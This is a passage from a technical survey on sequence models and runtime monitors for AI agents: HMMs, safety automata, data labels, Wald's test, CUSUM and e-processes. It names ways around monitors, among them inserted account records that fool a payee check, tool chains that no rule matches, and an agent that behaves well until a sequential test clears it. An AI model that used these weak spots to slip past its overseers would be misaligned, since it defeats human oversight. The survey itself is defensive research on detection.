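Suffix trees did worse when the shared pattern made up only a small part of each protein. Bejerano and Yona scored a protein by its average probability per amino acid, so a long unrelated stretch could outweigh a short match. In the 38 families where the shared region covered at least 90% of the sequence, the trees found 94.2% of members and Pfam's HMMs found 93.9%. In a family where the region covered only 9%, the tree found 73.9% of members. Leonardi (2006) likewise notes that suffix trees do worse on less conserved families.

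Bejerano and Yona then scored only the stretches that looked like the family. For one family, this raised the share of members found from 77.3% to 86.4%, though they had tuned the settings to that family.

### What an HMM cannot match

To store a detail, an HMM needs a separate copy of the state for every value the detail could have, as with the three intron states. This is practical for three values but infeasible for longer details, which have too many possible values.

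For example, an RNA molecule can fold back on itself so that its bases form pairs, usually A with U and G with C. In a hairpin, the first base of the stem pairs with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. To check a stem of ten pairs, an HMM would have to store the first ten bases until after the loop, which takes 4¹⁰ states, or about a million.

Biologists instead use stochastic context-free grammars, which are sets of rules with probabilities. One rule can produce both partners of a pair at once. For example, a rule can replace the symbol S with A S U, and another can then replace the inner S with G S C, which gives A G S C U. A few such rules cover stems of any length. The standard algorithm is much slower, though, because its running time grows with the cube of the sequence's length, while an HMM's grows only in proportion to the length.

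These grammars require the pairs to be nested inside one another. In the *matching* pattern, each letter of the new address corresponds to the letter in the same position in the old one, so the links cross. A context-free grammar cannot check copies of unlimited length, and it can check copies of limited length only by listing the possibilities, much as an HMM does.

Proteins have crossing links too. Two amino acids that are far apart in the chain may touch when the protein folds, and a change in one often goes with a change in the other. A profile HMM treats the two positions as independent once it knows its path through the states. To capture such contacts, biologists add pairwise couplings, which give a score to each combination of amino acids at two positions:

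*P*(*x*) ∝ exp( Σᵢ *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) )

Here *h*ᵢ scores the amino acid at position *i*, and *J*ᵢⱼ scores the pair at positions *i* and *j*. A protein with 100 positions has 4,950 pairs, each with 400 possible combinations, so the model has nearly two million coupling scores. Estimating them requires many related sequences, aligned so that position 12 refers to the same site in each protein. Agent runs have no such alignment, because the user might give the supplier's address at step 12 in one run and at step 90 in another.

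To store a name such as "Northfield", an HMM would need a separate state, with its own probabilities, for each of the 141 trillion possible ten-letter names. Recurrent networks avoid this because they carry a list of numbers instead of a probability distribution over separate states.

### HMMs on system calls

Warrender and colleagues (1999) tested whether HMMs detect intrusions better than simpler methods. They compared HMMs with stide, the version of stide that also flags rare sequences, and RIPPER, which learns rules for predicting the last system call in a sequence from the earlier ones. Each HMM had roughly one state for each different system call the monitored program used, usually about 40, and flagged any call that required a very improbable transition or emission.

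The researchers chose a threshold for each method that gave a detection rate above 95%, averaged over the programs:

| Method | Intrusions detected | Training time, largest data set |
|---|---|---|
| Stide | 96.9% | a few hours |
| Stide with rare sequences flagged | 96.9% | a few hours |
| RIPPER | 95.3% | a few hours |
| HMM | 96.9% | about two months |

RIPPER missed three traces of a tampered login program, and the other three methods each missed two. HMMs had the best average accuracy once false alarms were included, but no method was best for every program. Results varied more between programs than between methods. The way mismatches were counted also favoured HMMs, because one misplaced call can cause several mismatches in stide but usually only one in an HMM.

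Computers are much faster now, but HMMs still take longer to train than stide. Each pass of HMM training takes time proportional to the length of the data times the square of the number of states, and training needs several passes. Stide needs only one pass and has no states to calculate over. Warrender and colleagues concluded that methods weaker than HMMs were probably sufficient for this problem, and that the choice of data to monitor mattered more than the choice of model.

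Their conclusion does not apply to harm spread across a long run. The intrusions they studied caused clusters of unusual calls, which a short window can detect. They used HMMs to look for local events, and they note that a longer memory would have required more states. One state that mostly produced "read" might stand for several points in a program, so an HMM could accept the start of one routine followed by the end of another.

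HMMs have done better in other comparisons. *Detecting Intrusions through System Call Sequence and Argument Analysis*, by Maggi, Matteucci and Zanero, cites one in which HMMs performed considerably better than the other methods but required more computation, although the data are no longer available. Their own detector uses ordinary Markov chains to save computation. It first groups system calls by their arguments, such as file names, so that the chain can distinguish different uses of the same call.

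### Hidden attack stages and AI agents

HMMs are well suited to attacks with several stages. The hidden state can be the stage the attacker has reached, such as scanning, break-in or theft, and the observations can be the alerts from security software. If the attacker waits between stages, a high probability of staying in the same state helps preserve the effect of earlier alerts on the model's estimate of the current stage.

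*Real-Time Threat Classification in Multi-Agent Systems via Topology-Coupled Hidden Markov Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of connected physical machines. Each machine is in one of four hidden modes, which depends partly on the modes of its neighbours. The hardest mode to detect is a decoy, in which the attacker shapes a signal to look statistically like normal operation. The observations then reveal little, so the missing evidence has to come from the transitions between modes and from the neighbouring machines.

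Researchers have also fitted HMMs to AI agents, mainly to describe the agents' work. *AutoSpec* (2026) reduces the tool calls of eight coding agents to five symbols, such as read, write and build, and fits one HMM to all of them, with five states that correspond to phases of work. The reading phase accounted for 16% of Opus 5.5's calls and 53% of GLM 5.3's. A monitor could look for unusual phases, but these states describe what an agent is doing now, and the reading phase ends as soon as the agent starts to write.

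In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) compared a simpler model, a finite-state machine with one visible state for each type of action, with nine baselines, including HMMs. They objected that an HMM's hidden states are hard to interpret. Across twelve public data sets, knowing the previous action reduced the entropy of the next one by 51 to 68%. Features from the finite-state machines predicted which runs would fail, with a score of up to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

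These results show that agents' actions are quite regular, but each machine's state depends only on the latest action. In the running example, the machine would be in the same state after one w as after 50, whether or not an r came earlier. Detecting task failure also differs from detecting deliberate harm, which may occur in a run that completes its task perfectly.

Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, address hidden harm more directly by treating hostile intent as the hidden state of an AI system that retrieves documents and calls tools. The exact forward update is impractical because the state would have to include the contents of documents, the agent's reasoning and the attacker's strategy. Instead, a language model writes a short summary of the evidence so far and revises it at each checkpoint.

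Removing the summary raised the success rate of attacks hidden in retrieved text by 26.4 percentage points. The full defence was much less effective against attacks that made the system choose the wrong tool, cutting their success rate only by a factor of 1.29. The summary covers the handling of one query, so these tests do not show how well such a belief would last over hundreds of steps.

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, keeps the numerical update but has a language model supply the evidence. At each step, the language model gives a probability *q*(*j*) for each hidden state, and the filter combines it with the predicted belief:

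new belief(*j*) ∝ *q*(*j*)^η × predicted belief(*j*)

The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the language model's output gets. Dixon tested the method on stock-market conditions, not on misbehaving agents.

In a long agent run, the choice of η could determine whether the monitor retains what it inferred from earlier steps. Suppose the belief in a permanent "has read" state is 0.99, and the language model sees only the current step. If it rates each of the next 50 ordinary steps as 60% likely to come from a clean agent, the belief falls to less than one in a million with η = 1, but only to 0.93 with η = 0.1. A language model with no evidence about the past should output 50% at such steps, because even a slight lean towards "clean" adds up over many steps.

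## Safety states designed by hand

A designer who knows in advance which facts matter can have the monitor store them directly. For example, if the log records that an agent opened a confidential file, the monitor can store that fact without estimating anything and keep it however many steps follow. A hidden Markov model has to estimate its state from indirect evidence, so what it inferred from an early step can fade.

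### A two-state monitor for the running example

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Each monitor is an automaton, which is a set of states with a list of the steps that each state permits and the state that follows each step. Schneider's first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. In the symbols of the running example, the automaton looks like this:

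| Current state | After w (other work) | After r (reads confidential file) | After e (sends external message) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing read | Nothing read | Has read | Nothing read |
| Has read | Has read | Has read | Blocked |

In the harmful run, the r moves the automaton to "has read" and the 50 w's leave it there, so the monitor blocks the e when the agent proposes it. The harmless run stays in "nothing read", so the monitor allows its message. The result doesn't depend on how many steps separate the r from the e or which tools the agent uses in between. The designer can add a symbol for approval that moves the automaton back to "nothing read".

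Once the agent reads anything confidential, however, the rule blocks every external message for the rest of the run, even one that only books a meeting room.

Schneider also proved that such monitors can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes certain at some definite step. A monitor can't enforce "the agent must eventually delete its copies", because the agent could always do so later, but it can enforce a 100-step deadline. It also can't enforce a rule that depends on what would have happened in other runs. This excludes the strictest definition of a leak, under which a message reveals a secret if a different secret would have led to a different message. Practical monitors instead enforce a rule that also blocks some harmless messages.

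### Totals, addresses and scattered pieces

The two-state automaton handles the *order* pattern, and a running total handles *accumulation*.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to risk in general. Rules and a language model give each step a risk score, which the monitor subtracts from one budget for the whole run. The monitor rejects a step if the estimated risk exceeds what remains. With GPT-5.2 as the agent's model, attacks through the user's prompt succeeded 48.4% of the time under the full method and 81.3% without the budget. But without the budget, the monitor couldn't block anything. For Llama 3 70B, the attack success rate without the budget was 87.75%, the same as with no defence. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a shared budget works better than a separate limit on each step.

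*Matching* requires the monitor to store a value. The automata in *Trident* (2026) have registers, so they can save a value that a tool returned and compare it with the arguments of a later call. But an exact comparison can't distinguish the misspelled "Northfeild" address from the address of a genuine new supplier.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of storing known payees. They replayed recorded runs of GPT-4o agents from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. On banking tasks, flagging every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44% of harmless runs. Flagging only transfers to payees who hadn't appeared in earlier account records caught 70% of successful attacks and flagged 24% of harmless runs. There were only 25 harmless banking runs,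 so false alarms fell from 11 to six.

An attacker can also tamper with the monitor's memory. When Kekatos and colleagues inserted one line that looked like an account record and named the attacker, the monitor accepted 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by having the monitor trust a payee only if the name came from the response to a lookup the agent had made. After that, none of the inserted lines worked, and detection stayed the same.

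Ordering rules also depend on what the log contains. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules that require approval before a risky action, such as deleting something or moving money. On AgentDojo, these rules caught 70.1% of successful attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. None of the 6,899 recorded runs contained an approval, because the user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything later. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type, whatever came before it.

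An automaton can detect *combination* only if its designer has listed the pieces in advance. Kekatos and colleagues also tested their five rules on 483 attack chains from another benchmark, STAC, in which individually harmless calls add up to harm. The rules missed 136 chains because the final action, such as a change to a spam filter or a calendar, didn't fit any of the five types.

### Labels that follow data

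Labeling the data instead of the agent is a more precise way to prevent leaks. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload a company's status reports to an outside site but not the company's inventory, which is labeled "sensitive".

1. The agent uploads report.txt. The file is public, so the monitor allows it.
2. The agent copies the inventory over report.txt. The monitor allows this and changes the label of report.txt to "sensitive".
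3. The agent runs the same upload command as in step 1. The monitor blocks it.

If the agent first moves the inventory through several temporary files, each new file gets the label of the file it was copied from. The monitor needs one label per file, however many steps or copies separate the original from the upload. A rule that searches a log of past events must instead reconstruct the chain of copies, and Sistla and colleagues note that existing monitors of this kind can follow only a fixed number of links.

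Tether determines what a command does by running it in an isolated copy of the file system and tracing its system calls, rather than relying on its wording. It makes the changes permanent only if the rules allow them. In tests on two benchmarks of programming and system-administration tasks, it blocked all 344 attacks and flagged 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. A language-model monitor, Claude Code's Auto Mode running on Claude Sonnet 5, caught 91.6% of the attacks and flagged 9.7% of the harmless runs.

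These tests included only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined their rules on traces from the benchmarks, so new attacks might succeed more often. By their count, 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would need a monitor that reads content. For example, no label changes when an agent writes malicious code into a file it has permission to edit.

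Labels can also spread too far. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands such as a text search through a whole folder, which opens secret files along with everything else. The problem is worse when data passes through the agent's language model. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), a designer can currently only assume that a model's output carries every label on its input. On a long task, nearly everything the agent writes may end up labelled secret.

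Tether reduces this spread by labelling only the destination when a command copies a file without showing its contents to the agent. Other systems let labels spread and add a second check. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent that has seen sensitive output stays labelled for the rest of the session, and a language model judges its later uploads. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) compares an outgoing message with all the sensitive records the agent may have used, which can detect paraphrased data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points to an older remedy, declassification, in which a rule permits the release of specified information despite its label.

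### SafetyDrift: forecasting a violation

The monitors so far wait until the agent proposes a forbidden step. Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift tries to warn earlier by estimating how likely a violation is within the next few steps. Its state has three parts:

| Part of the state | Possible values | What the monitor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | None, public, internal, sensitive, credentials | The most sensitive so far |
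| Tool escalation | Read-only, file writing, code execution, network | The strongest so far |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible, partly reversible, irreversible | The value for the latest action |

The first two parts of the state can never decrease, so an early read still affects the risk level hundreds of steps later. The monitor checks twelve rules in sequence to map each of the 60 possible states to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Sensitive data alone is rated mild, and credentials alone are rated elevated. Sensitive data together with network use is rated critical, or violated if the latest action is also irreversible.

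In the running example, reading the file raises the risk to mild if the file counts as sensitive. Ordinary work with read-only tools leaves the risk at mild, and sending the message then counts as a violation. But keeping only the maximum risk level loses the order of events. If the agent sends a harmless message first and reads the sensitive file afterwards, the state is critical, and the next irreversible action counts as a violation even if it only deletes a local file.

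Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, which gave 357 traces with 2,947 steps. They used 285 traces to count how often each risk level followed each other one, and kept 72 for testing. The result is an absorbing Markov chain, meaning that the process can never leave the "violated" level once it enters. If **P** is the table of transition probabilities, the chance of a violation within *h* steps from level *i* is

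[**P**ʰ]ᵢ,violated

For instance, an agent at the critical level has a 7% chance of committing a violation at each step and otherwise stays at that level. The chance of a violation within five steps is therefore 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%.

When all tasks were pooled, the mild level had a 46.3% chance of leading to a violation within five steps, which made it look more dangerous than the critical level. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that mild states were especially common in communication tasks, every one of which ended in a violation. They therefore fitted a separate chain to each of the four task categories. The chance of a violation within five steps of the mild level was 85.1% in communication tasks but below 5% in system administration and debugging.

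The chain also implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs forever. As the paper acknowledges, real agents finish their tasks and stop, so the chance of a violation within the expected task length matters more.

The monitor did much better on the test traces than the alternatives:

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Language model shown one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
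| Language model shown the three most recent steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keyword rule for risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |

Part of this advantage comes from the labels. The rules that define the monitor's state were also used to label runs as violations. These rules relied mostly on the tool and the type of file, and didn't cover what a message contained. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that a run could therefore count as a violation even if the agent removed all personal details before sending a summary. A language model that correctly passed the clean message would then be marked as missing a violation.

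### Does SafetyDrift's state help?

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested whether the monitor would work better if it used earlier states as well as the current one. Their models predicted the next state correctly 75.3% of the time from the current state, 81.6% from the last two states and 83.6% from the last three. A monitor that used the last two states had the same recall and false positive rate as the original, so they kept the simpler one.

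Even the first-order model uses distant history, because each state already contains the most sensitive data and the strongest tool from the whole run. The model therefore doesn't show that the last action or two is enough.

The equal detection rates also don't show that the state contains all the history a monitor needs. On these tasks, a monitor could do equally well with no history at all, as the paper's own counts show:

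| Task category | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flags every communication and data-handling task before the agent takes its first step would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). Dhodapkar and Pishori gave the test set the same mix of categories and violations as the training set, so the rule should catch about 36 of the 38 test violations and flag about 4 of the 34 safe test runs, which matches SafetyDrift's results.

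SafetyDrift receives the task category as an input and may be relying mostly on it. For data-handling tasks, its predicted chance of a violation within five steps is between 56% and 67% from every state, so a 50% threshold would flag every run regardless of what the agent did. To show that the state helps, a test would have to use it to separate violating runs from safe ones within a category. Data handling is the best candidate, but the test set contains only about four safe data-handling runs.

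The order test shows that earlier states help predict the next one, but this is weak evidence about harm. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed data exposure from the state, next-state accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.9%, even though their rules can't recognise a leak without it.

Because the traces were short, the results also provide little evidence about long gaps. In the pooled chain, the mild level has a 74% chance of lasting one more step, so its chance of lasting through the 50 w's of the running example is about one in three million.

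### ProbGuard: testing the intervention

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) also combines hand-designed states with a learned Markov chain, but it tests what happens when the monitor intervenes. The designer chooses a set of yes-or-no questions, and each combination of answers is a state. For a household robot, the questions might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The designer also marks the unsafe states and rules out impossible transitions.

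The monitor estimates the transition probabilities from recorded runs. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 times, a probability of about 17%. At each step, the monitor computes the chance that the run will never reach an unsafe state and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold. It can stop the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt.

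Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

A monitor that stops most runs will prevent most harm even if it can't tell which runs are dangerous. But stopping runs at random until only 10.4% of tasks were completed would have left about 7% unsafe, compared with ProbGuard's 2.6%, so ProbGuard's forecasts identify dangerous runs better than random stopping does. Stopping runs based on those forecasts still lost most of the useful work, while issuing warnings preserved far more of it.

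Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system, which doesn't use a language model. In all seven scenarios, the monitor warned before the car broke a traffic law or crashed. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation or crash. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before, but the monitor also flagged every safe drive.

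Some traffic laws set a deadline, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light. The current facts don't include how long the car has been waiting, so Wang and colleagues add a countdown automaton. For a deadline of 100 control cycles, the automaton has 103 states, and the monitor must track each in combination with the states of the road.

Each chain was trained on only 30 traces. According to the paper's analysis, a formal guarantee requires between 185 and about 100,000 traces, depending on the setting and the strength of the guarantee. Even that guarantee covers only errors from having too little data. If the designer leaves out of the states an early fact that affects what happens later in the run, more traces won't correct the forecast.

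## Adding up weak evidence over a long run

A cumulative score requires less foresight than a safety state, which only helps with facts that the designer thought to store. The designer needs to know only that some steps are more common in harmful runs than in honest ones, and the monitor adds up these hints in a single number. A hint at step 3 can count as much as one at step 400, though some popular ways of adding up hints lose the early ones.

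### Wald's test

Suppose a step *x* has probability *p*₁(*x*) in harmful runs and *p*₀(*x*) in honest ones. Its log-likelihood ratio is

λ(*x*) = ln [*p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)]

A step that is four times as likely in harmful runs as in harmless ones has a log-likelihood ratio of ln 4, or 1.39, and a step that is a quarter as likely has one of −1.39. If the steps are independent, the sum of their log-likelihood ratios measures the evidence from the whole run.

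The statistician Abraham Wald turned this sum into a test in the 1940s. The designer chooses an acceptable false positive rate α and a desired recall *d*. After each step, the monitor adds the new ratio and does one of three things:

- It raises an alarm if the sum is at least ln [*d*/α].
- It declares the run honest if the sum is at most ln [(1 − *d*)/(1 − α)].
- Otherwise it waits for another step.

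With α = 1% and *d* = 99%, the thresholds are about +4.6 and −4.6. They don't depend on which steps are suspicious or how suspicious they are.

The upper threshold limits false alarms because any sequence of steps that triggers the alarm is at least *d*/α times as likely in harmful runs as in honest ones. Summing over all such sequences shows that the chance of an alarm in an honest run is at most α/*d*, or 1.01% here. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the test to check whether an agent's success rate has dropped. It also cites Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average. The proof assumes independent observations from the same distribution.

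### Catching port scans

Attackers looking for a way into a network often try many addresses to see which ones answer. They don't know which machines exist, so most of their connections fail. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) used Wald's test to detect these scans in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*. They assumed that 80% of an ordinary visitor's connections succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. Each failure adds 1.39 to the sum and each success subtracts 1.39, so four failures in a row are enough to raise an alarm.

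They compared the test with two intrusion-detection programs on one day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Bro, as the laboratory had set it up, flagged a visitor after 20 addresses. Snort flagged a visitor that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds.

| Detector | Scanners caught | Alarms that were correct | Average addresses contacted before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | 96.0% | 96.3% | 4.1 |
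| Bro | 15.0% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 12.6% | 61.5% | 14.1 |

Wald's test flagged 30 of 2,811 harmless visitors, or 1.1%, close to the 1% target. Web crawlers and proxies caused most of the false alarms.

The 96% figure partly reflects how the scanners were labelled. Jung and colleagues had labelled 692 of the 813 as suspects because at least 80% of the addresses these visitors tried had failed, and the test uses the same signal. They call their own argument "nearly circular". The other 121 are better evidence because Bro had identified them separately. Wald's test caught all of them, after four addresses on average instead of 21.

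A scanner can evade Snort by trying fewer than five addresses a minute. Wald's test doesn't depend on the time between connections, so slowing down doesn't help unless the scanner makes too few attempts to reach the threshold. Five of 32 known worms at the laboratory escaped this way, having contacted at most five addresses each.

Later work dealt with other weaknesses. In *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004) combined an improved test with a limit on the rate of connections, because worms can spread within minutes. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) addressed networks where machines and services come and go. For very slow scans spread over several sources, Jung and colleagues point to SPICE, an older system that gathered traffic for days or weeks and searched it for clusters,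 but required much more computation.

Wald's test also stops once it reaches a decision, which is a bigger problem for agents than for port scans. Jung and colleagues' software never rechecked a visitor it had cleared, so a scanner could connect to four working servers and then probe freely. An agent that behaves well at first and turns harmful at step 300 could escape detection in the same way.

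### CUSUM: a sum that never falls below zero

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, for quality control in factories. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, has no lower threshold and starts again from zero whenever the evidence turns negative:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + λ(*x*ₜ))

The monitor raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*. During honest work the ratios are negative on average and *W* stays near zero, so even a long stretch of good behavior can't offset later evidence of harm. Once harm begins, the ratios are positive on average and *W* climbs.

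With a threshold of *b*, an honest agent takes at least *e*ᵇ steps on average to trigger a false alarm, so *b* = 13.8 gives an average of at least about a million steps. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes how researchers later proved that CUSUM is optimal, meaning that no other method with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the designer knows both distributions. The delay is roughly *b* divided by the average evidence per harmful step.

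*SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect attacks that persuade a chatbot to break its rules over several turns. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds and subtracts the average log-odds from harmless conversations. This is risky in long runs because harmless turns then have no downward drift, so random noise slowly pushes the sum up. If the noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the sum will average about 2 after ten turns and 25 after 1,000. A monitor for long agent runs has to subtract more than the harmless average.

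### Five hints, 200 steps apart

Suppose a 1,000-step run contains five suspicious steps, one every 200 steps. Each suspicious step scores +1, and every ordinary step scores −0.01. The CUSUM statistic *W* rises to 1 at the first suspicious step and is back at zero 100 steps later. The 199 ordinary steps between suspicious steps are enough to subtract 1.99, so *W* always returns to zero before the next one. It therefore never exceeds 1, the same maximum it would reach with a single suspicious step. A plain sum of the scores ends at 5 − 9.95 = −4.95.

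Adding up only the *k* largest scores avoids this dilution. With *k* = 5, the total is 5 wherever the hints appear in the run, and the monitor stores only five scores.

But letting old evidence fade, as CUSUM does, may be correct. If +1 and −0.01 are true log-likelihood ratios, suspicious steps must make up about 0.58% of the steps in honest runs and 1.57% in harmful ones. An honest run of 1,000 steps then contains 5.8 suspicious steps on average, so finding five is no evidence of harm. A top-five sum with a threshold of 5 would flag about 68% of honest runs of this length.

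The +1 often comes from a risk score that nobody has checked against real frequencies. Suppose suspicious steps make up 0.1% of honest runs and 0.5% of harmful ones. For 1,000-step runs, the top-five rule is a good detector and flags only about 0.4% of honest runs. For 5,000-step runs, it flags 56% of honest runs. A longer run has more chances to collect five high scores, so the threshold has to rise with the length of the run.

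CUSUM's apparent weakness came mostly from a badly set penalty for ordinary steps, which correcting the ratios also fixes. At these frequencies, a suspicious step should score ln 5, or 1.61, and an ordinary one −0.004. Each gap between hints now subtracts only 0.8, so the five hints bring *W* to 4.85, a level that fewer than 1% of honest 1,000-step runs would reach.

Harmful runs still add only about 0.004 units of evidence per step on average, so reaching a threshold of 13.8 would take about 3,400 steps. A single run may not contain enough evidence, which is one reason to add up suspicion across sessions or accounts.

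### Averages, maximums and percentiles

Many monitors use an exponential average instead of a sum. With *s*ₜ as the score of step *t*, the average is

*A*ₜ = β*A*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)*s*ₜ

An exponential moving average with decay rate β gives a score from *n* steps ago a weight of (1 − β)βⁿ, so it covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps. With β = 0.99, that is 100 steps, and a hint from 200 steps ago has 13% of the weight of a new one. Ignoring the scores of ordinary steps, five equally strong hints 200 steps apart raise this average only 15% higher than one hint does. With β = 0.999, they raise it 3.5 times as high as one hint does, but each hint then adds only a thousandth of its score to the average.

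Averaging scores over the whole run dilutes short episodes of misbehavior. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which scores attacks spread over several chat turns, argues for adding up evidence instead. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) rejects both the mean, because it can hide brief peaks, and the maximum, because one wrong score can dominate it. It uses the 95th percentile of the step scores, the level that only the top 5% exceed. In a 1,000-step run, 50 steps lie above that level, so five suspicious steps would barely change it.

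Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared several of these rules on agents that had silently failed their tasks. They scored each step by how far the agent's internal activations lay from those in successful runs. The results below give the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is guesswork:

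| Task | Maximum | Mean of top three | Mean of all steps | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, 150 runs | 0.810 | 0.725 | 0.651 | 0.596 |
| School mathematics, 300 runs | 0.809 | 0.853 | 0.840 | 0.656 |

In customer service runs, a single step in which the agent gave up often dominated, so taking the maximum score across steps worked best. In mathematics, a wrong answer disturbed several steps slightly, and pooling their scores helped. The maximum was best or tied for best on only three of 13 data sets. These runs contained mistakes, not sabotage, but they suggest that the rule for combining scores should match how the harm is spread across steps.

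PrefixGuard, a study of agent monitors cited in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), found that a monitor can rank runs well and still fail to give usable first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

### Keeping false alarms down over a whole run

If errors are independent, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% per step flags 39% of honest 500-step runs and 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of honest 1,000-step runs. To flag only 1% of honest 1,000-step runs, it would need a rate of about 0.001% per step.

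Setting the threshold on whole runs is more practical, because errors on neighbouring steps are rarely independent. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, do this for monitors that predict whether an agent will reach a correct answer:

1. Collect runs known to be good.
2. Record the highest score that each one reached at any step.
3. Set the threshold near the top of these maximums.

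The method needs at least 59 good runs to give 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 5%. It needs at least 299 for a 1% target and 2,995 for 0.1%. With the minimum number of runs, the threshold is the highest score among them. The runs must also resemble those the monitor will be used on, so a threshold set on 50-step runs gives no guarantee for 1,000-step runs.

An e-process can control false alarms without such a sample. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the run is honest. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or worse, so the gambler is unlikely to get rich. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's money *ever* reaches 1/α dollars is then at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm at $100 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 1%, no matter how long the run lasts or how often the monitor checks.

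The product of the steps' likelihood ratios is an e-process, and its logarithm is Wald's sum without the lower threshold. CUSUM gives a weaker guarantee than an e-process, since it will raise a false alarm if an honest run goes on long enough. But an e-process can lose most of its value during a long honest stretch and then needs much more evidence to recover. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) combines the two ideas in CUSUM-style detectors that limit how often false alarms occur, even when the designer doesn't know the exact distribution of honest behavior.

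The ratios are hard to estimate in practice. Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate classifier for each step number, using both successful and unsuccessful runs. For sabotage, an operator may have few harmful examples to train on, and few runs of any kind may reach step 400. Ville's exact guarantee also doesn't hold for estimated ratios, so the method instead sets its threshold using a calibration sample of whole runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that such a threshold can catch more bad runs than a threshold of 1/α, although an unlucky calibration sample can push the false positive rate above its target. Across six data sets and three agents, Sadhuka and colleagues' method controlled false alarms better than the alternatives they tested and caught more unsuccessful runs.

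*Who Drifted* (2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter. It monitored streams of scores that language models gave to other models' answers, looking for a change in the grader. The common method of repeatedly applying an ordinary significance test to recent scores raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one data set and 67% in the other. An e-process raised them on about 3%. A method related to CUSUM, with a calibrated threshold, also kept false alarms low, but it missed a subtle change that made the grader more lenient.

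All these guarantees assume that the calibration data contain no misbehavior. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses an e-process to detect a compromised server that smuggles out a model's parameters in its replies. The method's limit on false alarms requires a trusted period when the server is known to be clean, and applies to deviations that begin after that period.

### How little memory a test can use

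A cumulative score needs very little state. Hellman and Cover worked out the exact minimum for a test that has only *S* memory states and follows the same rules at every step. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, give their result. After unlimited independent observations, the lowest achievable error rate is

*P* = 1 / (1 + γ^((*S* − 1)/2))

Here γ is the largest value of *p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*) multiplied by the largest value of *p*₀(*x*)/*p*₁(*x*). For the port scans, γ is 4 × 4 = 16, so the error rate is 1.5% with four states and 0.4% with five.

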